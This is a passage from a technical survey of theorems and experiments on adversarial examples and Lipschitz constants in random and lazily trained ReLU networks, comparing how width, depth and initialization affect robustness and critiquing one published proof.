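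The attacker, however, chooses the direction after seeing the weights. Bubeck and colleagues therefore bound the change for all perturbations in the ball at once. They cover the ball with a fine grid, bound the change at every grid point, and then bound how much it can vary near each grid point. The last step is easy for a smooth network, but a ReLU network's gradient can jump over arbitrarily short distances, so they count the units that switch. With very high probability, at most $4d$ units switch between any point and its nearest grid point, and any $4d$ units together contribute at most about $\sqrt{d/m}$ to the gradient, up to a logarithmic factor.

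That contribution is small only if $m$ is much larger than $d$, so the theorem requires a minimum width of order $d\log^2d$. It also requires a maximum width, because the grid spacing shrinks as $m$ grows. Wider networks therefore require more grid points, and the bound that covers all the points at once becomes too weak when $m$ approaches $\exp(d^{0.24})$. Both limits come from the method of proof and do not by themselves suggest that networks outside this range are more robust.

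Bubeck and colleagues also point out that a single direction can produce adversarial examples for nearly all inputs. Since $\phi(z)=z/2+|z|/2$, the network is the sum of a random linear function, $\tfrac12v\cdot x$ with $v=m^{-1/2}\sum_ja_jw_j$, and a function that takes the same value at $x$ and $-x$. A step along $v$ could replace the gradient step in their proof, but it would have to be about 1.4 times longer, because $v$ makes an angle of about 45 degrees with the gradient at a typical input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found such universal perturbations in trained image classifiers in 2017.

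### Which widths and depths the theorems cover

Daniely and Schacham's theorem holds for ReLU networks of any fixed depth, provided the ratio of each layer's width to the previous layer's tends to zero as $d$ grows. Their attack uses gradient flow, which follows the gradient continuously, correcting the direction at every point. It therefore works even if the network isn't nearly linear, as long as the gradient never becomes small.

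The shrinking widths keep the gradient from becoming too small. A random matrix that sharply reduces the dimension still reaches every direction of the smaller space without the columns that belong to closed units, even if these are a large part of the total. The gradient is the product of the remaining matrices, and it has at least a constant length as long as a constant share of the units in each layer stays open. For an input of length $\sqrt d$, moving along the gradient over a distance of order $\sqrt{\log d}$ changes the output by more than its starting value. The constant in this distance grows exponentially with depth. Daniely and Schacham conjectured that the result also holds without shrinking widths and for convolutional networks.

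Bubeck and colleagues confirmed much of the conjecture for two-layer networks, showing that a single gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example. Their proof doesn't cover ReLU networks whose width is close to $d$ or exponential in $d$. For smooth nonlinearities, their theorem also covers widths near $d$, but the width must still be subexponential in $d$.

They also tested random networks with one to six hidden layers, using 100 networks and 100 inputs for each setting. With one hidden layer, and with $d$ and $m$ both above 50, a gradient step flipped the sign in every case. Deeper networks also reached a 100% success rate, at larger sizes. The search allowed steps of up to about 14, which is twice the input's length at $d=50$, so the success rate alone does not show that the perturbations were small. The average step needed and the gradient's length both stayed about constant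 as $d$ and $m$ grew, while the input's length grew as $\sqrt d$, which is better evidence that the perturbations were small relative to the input.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step result to any fixed number $\ell$ of hidden layers. The result requires the width of the narrowest layer, counting the input, to be at least a certain power of the logarithm of the largest width. Widths that are polynomials of one another meet this condition once they are large enough. The layers may narrow and widen in any order.

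The difficulty with several layers is again the grid over all perturbations. A ball of perturbations in the input space has $d$ dimensions, but its image after a layer with fewer than $d$ units has at most as many dimensions as that layer has units. Bartlett and colleagues therefore start a new, smaller grid at each such bottleneck. For a layer not much wider than the bottleneck before it, they show, as Daniely and Schacham did, that few of its units switch. For a much wider layer, they use the approach of Bubeck and colleagues.

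This theorem is asymptotic and gives no usable numbers. The proof raises the logarithm to the power $240\,\ell$, so even with one hidden layer and every unspecified constant set to 1, a network with all widths equal to $d$ would need more than $10^{780}$ units per layer. The constant in the perturbation bound also grows exponentially with $\ell$. But some limit on depth is necessary because extremely deep random networks compute almost constant functions.

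Montanari and Wu removed the upper limit on width. They found this limit puzzling because very wide random networks approach a Gaussian process (a random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian), and they saw no reason for the process to be more or less robust than a merely wide network. Their two-layer theorem lets $m$ and $d$ grow at any relative rate, so it covers both ReLU cases that Bubeck and colleagues had left open. It assumes output weights that are Gaussian instead of $\pm1$. They also proved a similar theorem for multi-layer networks.

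The improvement comes from studying $f$ only along the gradient instead of in a whole ball. A step $s\nabla f$ towards zero output mainly does two things to the sum in each open unit: it pushes the sum by about $s/\sqrt m$ in the direction that reduces the output's size, and it adds noise of about $s/\sqrt d$. In a wide network the noise is larger than the push, but it is independent from unit to unit and nearly cancels in the output. The $m$ pushes, each multiplied by an output weight of about $1/\sqrt m$, add up to a change of order $s$. No grid is needed, and the nonlinearity can be almost any non-constant continuous function whose derivative grows no faster than a polynomial.

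For such general functions, Montanari and Wu assume that the input's length is of order $\sqrt d$. If it were much shorter, nearly all units with $\sigma(t)=\max(0,t-1)$ would output zero, and a small perturbation would do nothing. They give an explicit success probability only for Lipschitz nonlinearities, a class that includes the ReLU. Their bound on the failure probability contains terms that shrink as $d^{-1/4}$ and $m^{-1/4}$. The first is still 0.13 at $d=3{,}072$, before multiplying by an unspecified constant, so the guarantee is weak at ordinary sizes.

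| Theorem | Depth | Nonlinearity | Width | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | fixed | ReLU | each layer much narrower than the last | gradient flow |
| Bubeck and colleagues | two layers | smooth | less than exponential in $d$ | one step |
| Bubeck and colleagues | two layers | ReLU | from about $d\log^2d$ to about $\exp(d^{0.24})$ | one step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | fixed | ReLU | narrowest layer above a power of the logarithm of the widest | one step |
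| Montanari and Wu | two layers | almost any | any width that grows with $d$ | one step |

All of these results concern fully connected networks without biases and with independent random weights. None of them proves anything about convolutional networks.

### Networks that have moved a little from their start

Training makes the weights depend on the data, so a theorem about independent weights no longer applies directly. Under lazy training, however, the weights move very little. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Ullah and colleagues, 2022) proves that in two-layer ReLU networks they move too little to eliminate adversarial examples close to the inputs.

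Their inputs have length 1 and their starting weights have variance 1. The output is again of order 1, but the gradient has length about $\sqrt{d/2}$. The output weights $a_j=\pm1$ stay fixed, and a network counts as lazy if every unit's weight vector satisfies

$$\|w_j-w_{j,0}\|\le\frac{C_0}{\sqrt m},$$

where $w_{j,0}$ is its starting value and $C_0$ is a constant. The width must lie between $d^{2.4}$ and a constant times $\exp(d^{0.24})$. For any fixed input, with high probability over the starting weights, a gradient step of length of order $1/\sqrt d$ then flips the sign of every lazy network at once.

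Because the theorem covers all lazy networks, it holds regardless of how training set the weights, even for inputs in the training set. Earlier work had shown that networks can fit their data and reach low test error while staying lazy, so low test error does not protect a lazy network from adversarial examples. For any distribution of inputs of length 1, at least 90% of inputs have a perturbation that produces a wrong label and whose size is at most of order $1/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors.

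Adversarial training doesn't remove these adversarial examples either, as long as the weights stay in the lazy-training region. Gao and colleagues proved in 2019 that adversarial training of very wide networks reaches a low robust training error, assuming that a robust network exists near the starting weights. Wang and colleagues suggest that this assumption may be false, although the two papers use different nonlinearities and treat the last layer differently.

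The theorem also applies to some networks that are not lazy. Multiplying all of a lazy network's first-layer weights by the same positive number does not change the sign of its output, so the rescaled network is equally vulnerable, however far its weights are from their initial values.

### Why the proof survives training

All three facts in the proof for random networks must still hold after the weights have moved. As in the earlier estimate for lazy training, moving each of the $m$ units by at most $C_0/\sqrt m$ changes the output by at most $C_0$, so the output stays bounded. A larger movement per unit would break this bound, so $1/\sqrt m$ is the largest rate the method allows.

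The movement affects the gradient in two ways. The open units' weight vectors change, which changes the gradient by at most $C_0$, by the same calculation. Some units also switch on or off, but only those whose starting sum was within $C_0/\sqrt m$ of zero. About $0.8\,C_0\sqrt m$ units start in that range, or 2.5% of them for $C_0=10$ and $m=100{,}000$. Wang and colleagues bound the resulting change in the gradient by about $\sqrt{C_0d}\,/m^{1/4}$, which is small compared with $\sqrt d$ when the network is wide. The gradient's length therefore stays at least $\sqrt d/4$ for large $d$ and $m$.

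Finally, the gradient must stay nearly constant along the attack. A unit can switch because the weights moved, the input moved, or both. Wang and colleagues show that the number of units whose state differs from the starting network's is still of order $\sqrt m$ at the perturbed input, and they combine this with the argument of Bubeck and colleagues.

Like the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, this one does not apply at practical sizes as stated. For the MNIST handwritten digits, with $d=784$, the lower limit on width, $d^{2.4}$, is about 9 million units, while the upper limit, $\exp(d^{0.24})$, is about 140. With all constants set to 1, no width satisfies both limits until $d$ reaches about 3 million. Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary networks follow the same scaling.

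### Experiments with lazy networks

Wang and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They varied $d$ from 25 to 784 by shrinking the images, and used widths of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. They stopped training if any unit left the lazy region, with $C_0$ between 10 and 40. Every network still had a test error below 1%.

For each test image, they found the shortest step along the gradient that changed the label. The gradient's length grew roughly as $\sqrt d$, and the ratio of the step's length to the image's length fell roughly as $1/\sqrt d$, as the theorem predicts. Networks whose weights could move further from initialization (larger $C_0$) needed somewhat longer steps. These step lengths are only upper bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, since a step in another direction might be shorter.

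In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues used adversarial training. They normalized the images to length 1, trained on perturbations from 100 steps of projected gradient descent, and repeatedly moved the weights back into the lazy region. With 1,000 units and $C_0=10$, the networks resisted perturbations of length up to about $5/\sqrt d$. Accuracy under attack fell to zero for slightly larger perturbations.

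At $d=784$ this threshold is 18% of the image's length. For an untrained network of this kind, the median distance to the nearest adversarial example is about $0.67/\sqrt d$, or 2.4%. So adversarial training within the lazy region increased the tolerated perturbation about sevenfold.

This is compatible with the theorem, which concerns how the vulnerable distance scales with $d$. A lazy network's output can grow to about $C_0$ while its gradient remains of order $\sqrt d$, so the proof allows the network to tolerate perturbations of size up to a constant times $C_0/\sqrt d$. The theorem implies that, for a fixed $C_0$, no lazy network can keep tolerating perturbations that are a fixed fraction of the input's length as $d$ grows. It does not rule out robustness at smaller radii, and a network that resists every perturbation below $5/\sqrt d$ may be robust enough for some purposes when $d$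 is small.

In a third experiment, Wang and colleagues fixed $d=784$ and the attack's length at 0.2, and varied the width and the distance the weights could move. Accuracy under attack was zero for small distances and rose abruptly when each unit's weights could move about $25/\sqrt m$. Beyond that distance, the networks were completely robust to the attack. Wang and colleagues conclude that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime.

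Small movements of the individual weight vectors can together change the network's gradient a lot. With 1,000 units, a movement of $25/\sqrt m$ is 0.79, less than 3% of the length of a typical weight vector. But the units' movements can together change the gradient by up to 25, and the starting gradient at this input dimension has a length of only about 20. The weights can therefore move far enough to cancel the random gradient that the proof relies on. If this cancellation makes the networks robust, the required $C_0$ should grow as $\sqrt d$. The experiment cannot test this, because it varied the width but not $d$.

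*On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (2022) also finds that the slope of the starting function makes a lazily trained network with large random starting weights less robust. Mirror initialization avoids this by making both the output and the input gradient zero at the start, so the theorem of Wang and colleagues does not apply. Any vulnerability must then come from the function that training adds, which is the minimum-norm interpolant for squared loss and infinite width.

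## Does depth by itself make an untrained network more sensitive?

Depth by itself makes an untrained network only slightly more sensitive, if the network is wide and has no biases. At any one input, the typical size of the gradient does not depend on depth. The Lipschitz constant, which is the size of the largest gradient anywhere in the input space, grows with depth, but only as $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers and $e\approx2.718$. A network with 100 hidden layers has a Lipschitz constant about 1.8 times that of a network with 2.

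Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) prove this in the October 2026 revision of *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*. *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023) had an upper bound that still grew exponentially with depth. In both papers, $L$ is the number of hidden layers, which is one less than the number of weight matrices. The weights have variance $2/m$ in every layer except the last, where the variance is 1. This is the NTK initialization for a network with one output. The typical size of the output therefore does not depend on depth, so any growth of the Lipschitz constant is growth relative to the output.

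### The gradient at one input

The matrix product for the gradient contains switches, the diagonal entries that record which ReLUs are open. These depend on the weights, which makes the product hard to analyse. Bartlett and colleagues show that, for a fixed input, the gradient has the same distribution as if a fair coin, independent of the weights, had set each switch. Dirksen and colleagues extend this result to symmetric biases, and it fails only if every unit in some layer is closed.

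With independent switches, if we fix everything except the first weight matrix, the gradient is a Gaussian vector with $d$ independent coordinates of equal variance. Its direction is therefore uniformly random at every width and depth. Without biases, the first-order adversarial distance depends only on $\|x\|$ and the angle between the gradient and the input, so its distribution is also the same at every width and depth.

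The gradient's length is harder to bound, because each layer stretches or shrinks the gradient a little. Dirksen and colleagues prove that the length lies between two constant multiples of $\sqrt d$ with high probability, provided $m$ is at least a constant times $L^2\ln(eL)$.

### Fluctuations in deep, narrow networks

The result above needs enough width because the random stretching accumulates with depth. Suppose a vector enters a layer with $m$ units. Its squared length is multiplied by

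$$\frac2m\sum_{i=1}^m\varepsilon_i g_i^2,$$

where the $g_i$ are standard Gaussians and each switch $\varepsilon_i$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. This factor has mean 1 and variance

$$\frac4m\Big(\frac32-\frac14\Big)=\frac5m.$$

Following the gradient backwards from the output gives the same variance per layer. Each layer multiplies the squared gradient length by a factor, so the logarithms of the factors add, and after $L$ layers the logarithm of the squared gradient length has a variance of about $5L/m$. If the layers have different widths $m_l$, $L/m$ becomes the sum of $1/m_l$ over the layers.

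Hanin studied in 2018 how depth and width determine whether gradients explode or vanish. Hanin and Nica followed in 2020 with a proof that the gradient's size becomes log-normal in the limit of large networks, which means that its logarithm becomes Gaussian. The calculation above gives the following typical spreads between random draws:

| Hidden layers | Width | $L/m$ | Typical factor up or down |
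|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 3.1 |

In the last row, the median gradient length is only 0.29 times the root-mean-square length. The average squared length still doesn't depend on depth, but a few draws with very steep gradients account for much of it.

These fluctuations make training less predictable, but they do not change the first-order distance in a network without biases, because the output and the gradient grow or shrink together. St-Arnaud and colleagues also note that networks used in practice usually have a small ratio of depth to width.

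### Why multiplying layer norms overstates the growth

The Lipschitz constant covers all inputs, including any an attacker might find where the layers stretch a perturbation unusually far. Multiplying the largest stretch of each layer gives a quick upper bound on it. The ReLU never increases the distance between two points, and a square Gaussian matrix whose entries have variance $2/m$ stretches vectors by at most about $2\sqrt2\approx2.8$. Ten additional layers therefore multiply the bound by about 33,000, and a hundred by about $10^{45}$.

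This bound assumes that the perturbation points in the most-stretched direction of every matrix. Each matrix stretches a typical vector only by a factor of $\sqrt2$, and zeroing half of the units cancels that on average. Because the matrices are independent, a perturbation that one layer stretches strongly is no more likely than any other to point in the next layer's most-stretched direction.

An attacker can choose the perturbation, but only from $d$ dimensions. With the switches held fixed, a wide layer stretches every vector in a given $d$-dimensional space by a factor between about $1-\sqrt{2d/m}$ and $1+\sqrt{2d/m}$. Over $L$ layers the stretch is at most about

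$$\Big(1+\sqrt{2d/m}\Big)^L\le e^{L\sqrt{2d/m}},$$

which is about 4 when $m=dL^2$. So with enough width, exponential growth disappears for any one pattern of switches. The remaining problem is that different inputs have different patterns.

*An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2019) conjectured an approximate lower bound for Gaussian networks that grows exponentially with depth once the weights are large enough. With hidden variance $2/m$, the bound would grow as $2^{L/2}$. The theorem of Dirksen and colleagues rules out this growth for wide ReLU networks without biases. The conjectured formula doesn't account for the units that the ReLU sets to zero.

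The Lipschitz constant can still grow exponentially with depth if the weights are larger. Changing the weight variance from $2/m$ to $c/m$ in every layer before the last multiplies the constant by $(c/2)^{L/2}$. If the network has no biases, this doesn't change any of its predicted labels, as in the comparison of LeCun and He initialization.

### From counting patterns to counting neighbourhoods

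For one hidden layer, Geuchen and colleagues determined the Lipschitz constant up to a constant factor. It is of order $\sqrt d$ at every width, whatever the distribution of the biases. For deeper networks they proved a lower bound of $\sqrt d/4$, with $m$ at least of order $dL^2$, and an upper bound of

$$C\,(3\sqrt2)^L\sqrt{d\,\ln\frac{em}{d+1}}.$$

The proof counts the switch patterns that can occur and takes the worst of them. Its rate in the width is useful because the two bounds differ only by the square root of a logarithm at fixed depth. However, it keeps the factor exponential in the depth that comes from multiplying layer norms. Buchanan, Gilboa and Wright had removed that factor in 2021 for networks without biases, but their bound grew with the logarithm of the width and required $m$ to be at least of order $d^4L$.

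Dirksen and colleagues use the fact that nearby inputs have nearly the same switches and therefore nearly the same gradient. If all the weights except those of the last layer are fixed, the slope of the network at a given input, in a given direction, is a sum of Gaussian terms with bounded total variance. The largest of $M$ such slopes is at most about $\sqrt{2\ln M}$, so they have to find how many clearly different slopes there are.

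A rough calculation gives the answer. If two inputs are separated by a small angle $\theta$, a share $\theta/\pi$ of the first-layer units switch between them. The correlation between the two gradients falls by about the same share at every layer, to roughly $(1-\theta/\pi)^L$. Inputs more than about $\pi/L$ apart therefore have clearly different gradients. The sphere of inputs contains on the order of $L^d$ patches of this size, and

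$$\sqrt{2\ln L^d}=\sqrt{2d\ln L}.$$

The choice of direction adds a term of order $\sqrt d$, bringing the total to $\sqrt{d\ln(eL)}$ up to a constant. The actual upper-bound proof covers the sphere at many levels of fineness and adds up the contributions from each level. For the lower bound, Dirksen and colleagues take inputs spaced about $1/L$ apart and compare the network's outputs at two points, about $1/L$ to either side of each input. They show that these differences vary enough from input to input for at least one to be large.

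Their previous version had the same upper bound but a lower bound of only $\sqrt d$, so the logarithm in the upper bound might have been an artifact of the proof. They gave that version to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked whether the gap could be closed. The model proposed comparing outputs instead of gradients and drafted a proof, which they checked and rewrote.

### What the bounds imply for attacks

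For networks without biases, and with high probability, the result is

$$\mathrm{Lip}_p(f)\asymp\begin{cases}\sqrt{d\,\ln(eL)}&1\le p\le2,\\[2pt] d^{\,1-1/p}\sqrt{\ln(eL)}&2\le p\le\infty,\end{cases}$$

where $p$ is the norm that limits the attacker and $\asymp$ means equal up to constant factors. Ignoring those factors, going from 2 to 100 hidden layers multiplies the Lipschitz constant by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(100e)}{\ln(2e)}}=\sqrt{\frac{5.61}{1.69}}\approx1.8.$$

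Geuchen and colleagues convert their bounds to standard He initialization by dividing by $\sqrt d$ (the different last layer adds only a factor of $\sqrt2$). The $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant then grows as $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$ and no longer depends on $d$. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the bound changes from $d\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$ to $\sqrt{d\ln(eL)}$, the same $\sqrt d$ growth that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found at a single input. Enlarging an image from 32 to 224 pixels per side therefore increases the $\ell_\infty$ bound sevenfold, much more than adding 98 layers does.

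For $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the largest gradient anywhere in the input space exceeds a typical one by a factor of only about $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$. The effect of an $\ell_1$ attack, in which the total change over all pixels is limited, depends instead on the largest coordinate of the gradient. This coordinate is about $\sqrt{\ln d}$ at a typical input, or 2.8 for $d=3{,}072$, but somewhere in the input space it reaches at least the order of $\sqrt d$, or 55. A few inputs are therefore about 20 times more sensitive to $\ell_1$ attacks than most, and measurements at randomly chosen inputs would probably miss them.

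The upper bound also implies that any $\ell_2$ attacker usually needs a perturbation of at least the order of $\|x\|/\sqrt{d\ln(eL)}$ to change the label, because the typical output is about as large as $\|x\|$. Depth can bring the decision boundary only slightly closer than the first-order estimate.

Depth may also make the first-order estimate too pessimistic. At 100 hidden layers, the gradient changes substantially over a distance of about 3% of the input's length. Some first-order distances for a 32 by 32 colour image are about that long, so the gradient would point in a different direction by the end of those steps.

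### How wide is wide enough?

The matching bounds require $m\ge C\,dL^6\ln(eL)$ with an unspecified constant $C$. The upper bound alone requires $m\ge C\,dL^4\ln^2(eL)$. With $d=3{,}072$ and every constant set to 1, the minimum widths are:

| Hidden layers | Gradient at one input | Upper bound on the Lipschitz constant | Matching bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 140,000 | 330,000 |
| 5 | 65 | 13 million | 130 million |
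| 10 | 330 | 340 million | 10 billion |
| 100 | 56,000 | $10^{13}$ | $1.7\times10^{16}$ |

Lee and colleagues' network, with five hidden layers of 2,048 units, is wide enough for the result at one input if the constant is moderate, but about 60,000 times too narrow for the matching bounds. The factor of 1.8 is therefore an extrapolation for practical networks. The proof uses the large powers of $L$ to control the switches in all layers and at all inputs at once, and nothing in it indicates that narrower networks behave differently.

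### Biases leave a wider gap

Without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number does not change the gradient, so it is enough to study inputs of length 1. With biases, inputs of different lengths can have different gradients. The biases stop mattering for very long inputs, but Dirksen and colleagues can prove this only beyond a length that grows as $3^L$. Covering a $d$-dimensional ball of that radius takes on the order of $3^{Ld}$ points, and the square root of the logarithm of that number contributes a factor of $\sqrt{Ld}$.

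For biases drawn from a fixed symmetric distribution such as a Gaussian, their bounds for $\ell_2$ attacks are

$$c\sqrt{d\ln(eL)}\ \le\ \mathrm{Lip}_2(f)\ \le\ C\sqrt d\,\big(\sqrt L+\sqrt{\ln m}\big).$$

At 100 hidden layers and a width of $1.7\times10^{16}$, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 7, ignoring constants. The lower bound holds for any biases, because far from the origin the network approaches its bias-free version, so somewhere it must be at least as steep as that version. Shrinking all biases by the same factor leaves the maximum slope unchanged, since it only moves the same slopes closer to the origin. The true growth with depth $L$ could be as slow as $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$ or as fast as $\sqrt L$, but for sufficiently wide networks it is not exponential.

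### Smooth activations and the first steps of training

In *Width Independent Bounds for the Local Lipschitz Constant of Deep Neural Networks*, Evangelidis and Krahmer (2026) replace the ReLU with smooth activations and prove upper bounds on the local Lipschitz constant that do not grow with width. The local constant covers only a limited region of inputs. The bounds hold for finite networks, both at random initialization and throughout lazy training, and numerical experiments support them.

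According to Dirksen and colleagues, these bounds grow exponentially with depth. There are no matching lower bounds, so this does not show that smooth networks actually become that sensitive. Dirksen and colleagues leave extending their own result to trained ReLU networks for future work. Bounds of this kind concern the network's steepest point, unlike the bound of Zhu and colleagues, which concerns average robustness after lazy training.

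Even for small networks, behaviour at initialization does not reliably predict how depth affects a network after ordinary training. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) describes five ReLU networks of different depths, with 64 units per hidden layer, trained on a one-dimensional version of the MNIST digits. Beyond two layers, both the upper and the lower estimates of the Lipschitz constant rose with each added layer, roughly as a power of the depth. The lower estimates showed no such trend before training, so much of the dependence on depth in these networks seems to have come from training.

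## What does lazy-training theory say about width, depth and initialization together?

Zhu and colleagues bound the perturbation stability of lazily trained ReLU networks. Once the width is far above the cube of the depth, their bound stops changing with width. Under He and NTK initialization it also stops changing with depth, while under LeCun initialization it shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt2$ with every added layer. For narrower networks, the bound first rises and then falls as width increases, and it usually grows with depth.

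The theorem only weakly supports the paper's title, which calls width good, depth bad and initialization ugly. It gives an upper bound on the average response to random noise and does not account for the size of the output. The peak also depends on a step of the proof that fails as written.

### The theorem

The network has $L$ weight matrices, $m$ units in each hidden layer, $d$ inputs, $o$ outputs and no biases. Inputs have length 1, and training uses the squared loss. The starting weights are Gaussian with standard deviation $\beta_1$ in the first matrix, $\beta$ in the $L-2$ matrices between hidden layers, and $\beta_L$ in the last. The ratio

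$$\gamma=\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{2/m}}$$

compares the hidden weights with He's choice, so it is 1 for He and NTK initialization and $1/\sqrt2$ for LeCun. For a small perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the theorem states that

$$\frac{\mathscr P(f,\epsilon)}{\epsilon}\lesssim\Big(\sqrt{L^3m^2\beta_1^2\beta_L^2}\;e^{-m/L^3}+\sqrt{m\,o\,\beta_1^2\beta_L^2}\Big)\gamma^{L-2},$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. A larger value means a less robust network on average.

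The second term describes the untrained network, and one can derive it directly. The first layer multiplies the expected squared length of a perturbation by $m\beta_1^2/2$, each matrix between hidden layers multiplies it by $\gamma^2$, and the last layer multiplies it by $o\beta_L^2$. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ therefore changes the output by a root-mean-square amount of

$$\epsilon\,\sqrt{\tfrac12\,m\,o\,\beta_1^2\beta_L^2}\;\gamma^{L-2}.$$

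This calculation holds at every width. The first term of the theorem is meant to cover the change that training makes to the gradient.

Under He initialization, $\beta_1^2\beta_L^2=4/(dm)$, so the two terms become $2\sqrt{L^3m/d}\,e^{-m/L^3}$ and $2\sqrt{o/d}$. Doing the same for the other two and dropping constant factors gives:

| Initialization | Bound on $\mathscr P(f,\epsilon)/\epsilon$ |
|---|---|
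| LeCun | $\big(\sqrt{L^3m/d}\;e^{-m/L^3}+\sqrt{o/d}\big)\,2^{-(L-2)/2}$ |
| He | $\sqrt{L^3m/d}\;e^{-m/L^3}+\sqrt{o/d}$ |
| NTK | $\sqrt{L^3m/o}\;e^{-m/L^3}+1$ |

An earlier workshop version by Zhu and colleagues had 1 in place of $\sqrt{o/d}$. For MNIST, with $d=784$ and $o=10$, $\sqrt{o/d}$ is about 0.11, which makes the later bound about nine times tighter.

### A worked example

For He initialization on MNIST with depth $L=4$, the first term is $\sqrt{64m/784}\;e^{-m/64}$. It peaks at a width of $m=L^3/2=32$ units, where it is 0.98, almost nine times the constant term of 0.11. It falls to 0.08 at 256 units and 0.002 at 512.

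Deeper networks have higher peaks at larger widths. The whole bound, with the omitted constants set to 1, is:

| Depth | Width at the peak | 128 units | 1,024 units | 4,096 units | 16,384 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 108 | 3.4 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 256 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 500 | 11 | 13 | 1.3 | 0.11 |

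Under He initialization, increasing the depth from 2 to 10 multiplies the theorem's bound by about 100 at a width of 128 units, but makes no difference at 16,384 units. The bound therefore worsens with depth only for networks that are narrow for their depth.

LeCun initialization multiplies each row by $2^{-(L-2)/2}$, which is 1/16 at depth 10. The bound then shrinks steadily with depth in a wide network, but at 128 units it first rises from 0.11 at depth 2 to about 0.9 at depths 7 and 8.

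The positions of the peaks are only rough, because the proof leaves an unspecified constant $c$ in the exponent. With $e^{-cm/L^3}$, the peak moves to $L^3/(2c)$. Zhu and colleagues call the rising part of the curve under-parameterized and the falling part over-parameterized, meaning that the network has many more parameters than training examples. But the number of training examples does not appear in the bound. At depth 10 and the peak width of 500, a network for MNIST has 2.4 million weights, or 40 per training image, so it is already over-parameterized by that definition.

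### From starting weights to trained weights

The proof splits the trained gradient into the gradient at the start and the change since then. It bounds the change with a lemma that Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved in 2019. Suppose training moves each weight matrix by at most $\omega$, measured by the largest stretch of the difference. The proof may also choose an integer $s$, which limits how many units switch on or off. The gradient then changes by at most about

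$$A\sqrt{L^3s\log m+L^3\omega^2m},\qquad A=\sqrt{m/2}\;\beta_1\beta_L\gamma^{L-2},$$

except with a probability of about $e^{-s\log m}$.

Zhu and colleagues choose $s\log m=m/L^3+\omega^2$. The failure probability becomes $e^{-m/L^3-\omega^2}$, which is where the factor $e^{-m/L^3}$ comes from, and the limit on the change becomes

$$\delta=A\sqrt{m+L^3\omega^2(m+1)}.$$

They solve this equation for $\omega$ and substitute the result into the failure probability, which gives

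$$\Pr(\text{change}>\delta)\le\exp\Big(-\frac{\delta^2/A^2+m^2}{L^3(m+1)}\Big).$$

Integrating the right-hand side over $\delta$ from zero to infinity bounds the average change and gives the first term of the theorem.

$\omega$ measures how far training moved the weights, so it has one value for a given training run. The lemma then gives one limit $\delta$, at least $A\sqrt m$, and provides no information about smaller changes. But the integral treats $\omega$ as if it could take whatever value matches each $\delta$. At $\delta=0$, the inequality would imply that training leaves the gradient exactly unchanged except with a probability of about $e^{-m/L^3}$. No network that has learned anything could satisfy this, since the probability is less than one in five million for $L=4$ and 1,000 units.

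The identity $f(x)=\nabla f(x)\cdot x$ shows how much the gradient has to change. If training moves the output at $x$ from $f_0(x)$ to $f_t(x)$, then

$$\|\nabla f_t(x)-\nabla f_0(x)\|\ge\frac{|f_t(x)-f_0(x)|}{\|x\|}.$$

To fit a label, training must change the network's output by an amount that does not shrink as the network widens, so the change in the gradient cannot vanish either.

The lemma also restricts the width, because it requires $s$ to lie between about $d/\log m$ and $m/(L^3\log m)$. This range is empty unless $m$ is at least about $dL^3$, which is about 50,000 units for MNIST at depth 4. Even with $d$ replaced by 1, the minimum width would be about $L^3 = 64$, twice the width at which the curve peaks. With the constants set to 1, the proof therefore does not cover the rising part of the curve.

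The other half of the claim, that perturbation stability levels off in very wide networks, has better support under He and NTK initialization. Wang and colleagues' estimates for two-layer lazy networks imply it, because training changes the gradient by an amount that stays bounded as the width grows. The claim is plausible for deeper networks, but this proof does not establish it for them.

### Why earlier bounds grow with width

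Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, studied networks whose weights stay close to their starting values during adversarial training. They bounded the largest input gradient within a small ball around $x$ by a constant times $\sqrt{mH}$, where $H$ is the number of hidden layers. From this they concluded that wider networks are more vulnerable. (They also use the term "perturbation stability", but for the share of inputs whose label an attack cannot change, so in their paper larger values are better.)

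Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, bounded the expected Lipschitz constant of a network with random weights, without any training, by

$$\prod_{j=1}^{L}\big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j.$$

Here $h_{j-1}$ and $h_j$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs of layer $j$, and $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of its weights. Under NTK initialization with one output and $m$ much larger than $d$, the first factor is about $\sqrt2$, each of the $L-2$ middle factors is $2\sqrt2$, and the last is about $\sqrt m$. The product is $2^{(3L-5)/2}\sqrt m$.

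Zhu and colleagues restated both results as bounds on their own measure for this initialization. With constants set to 1, the three bounds compare as follows:

| Depth | Width | Zhu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,024 | 1 | 64 | 360 | 1 |
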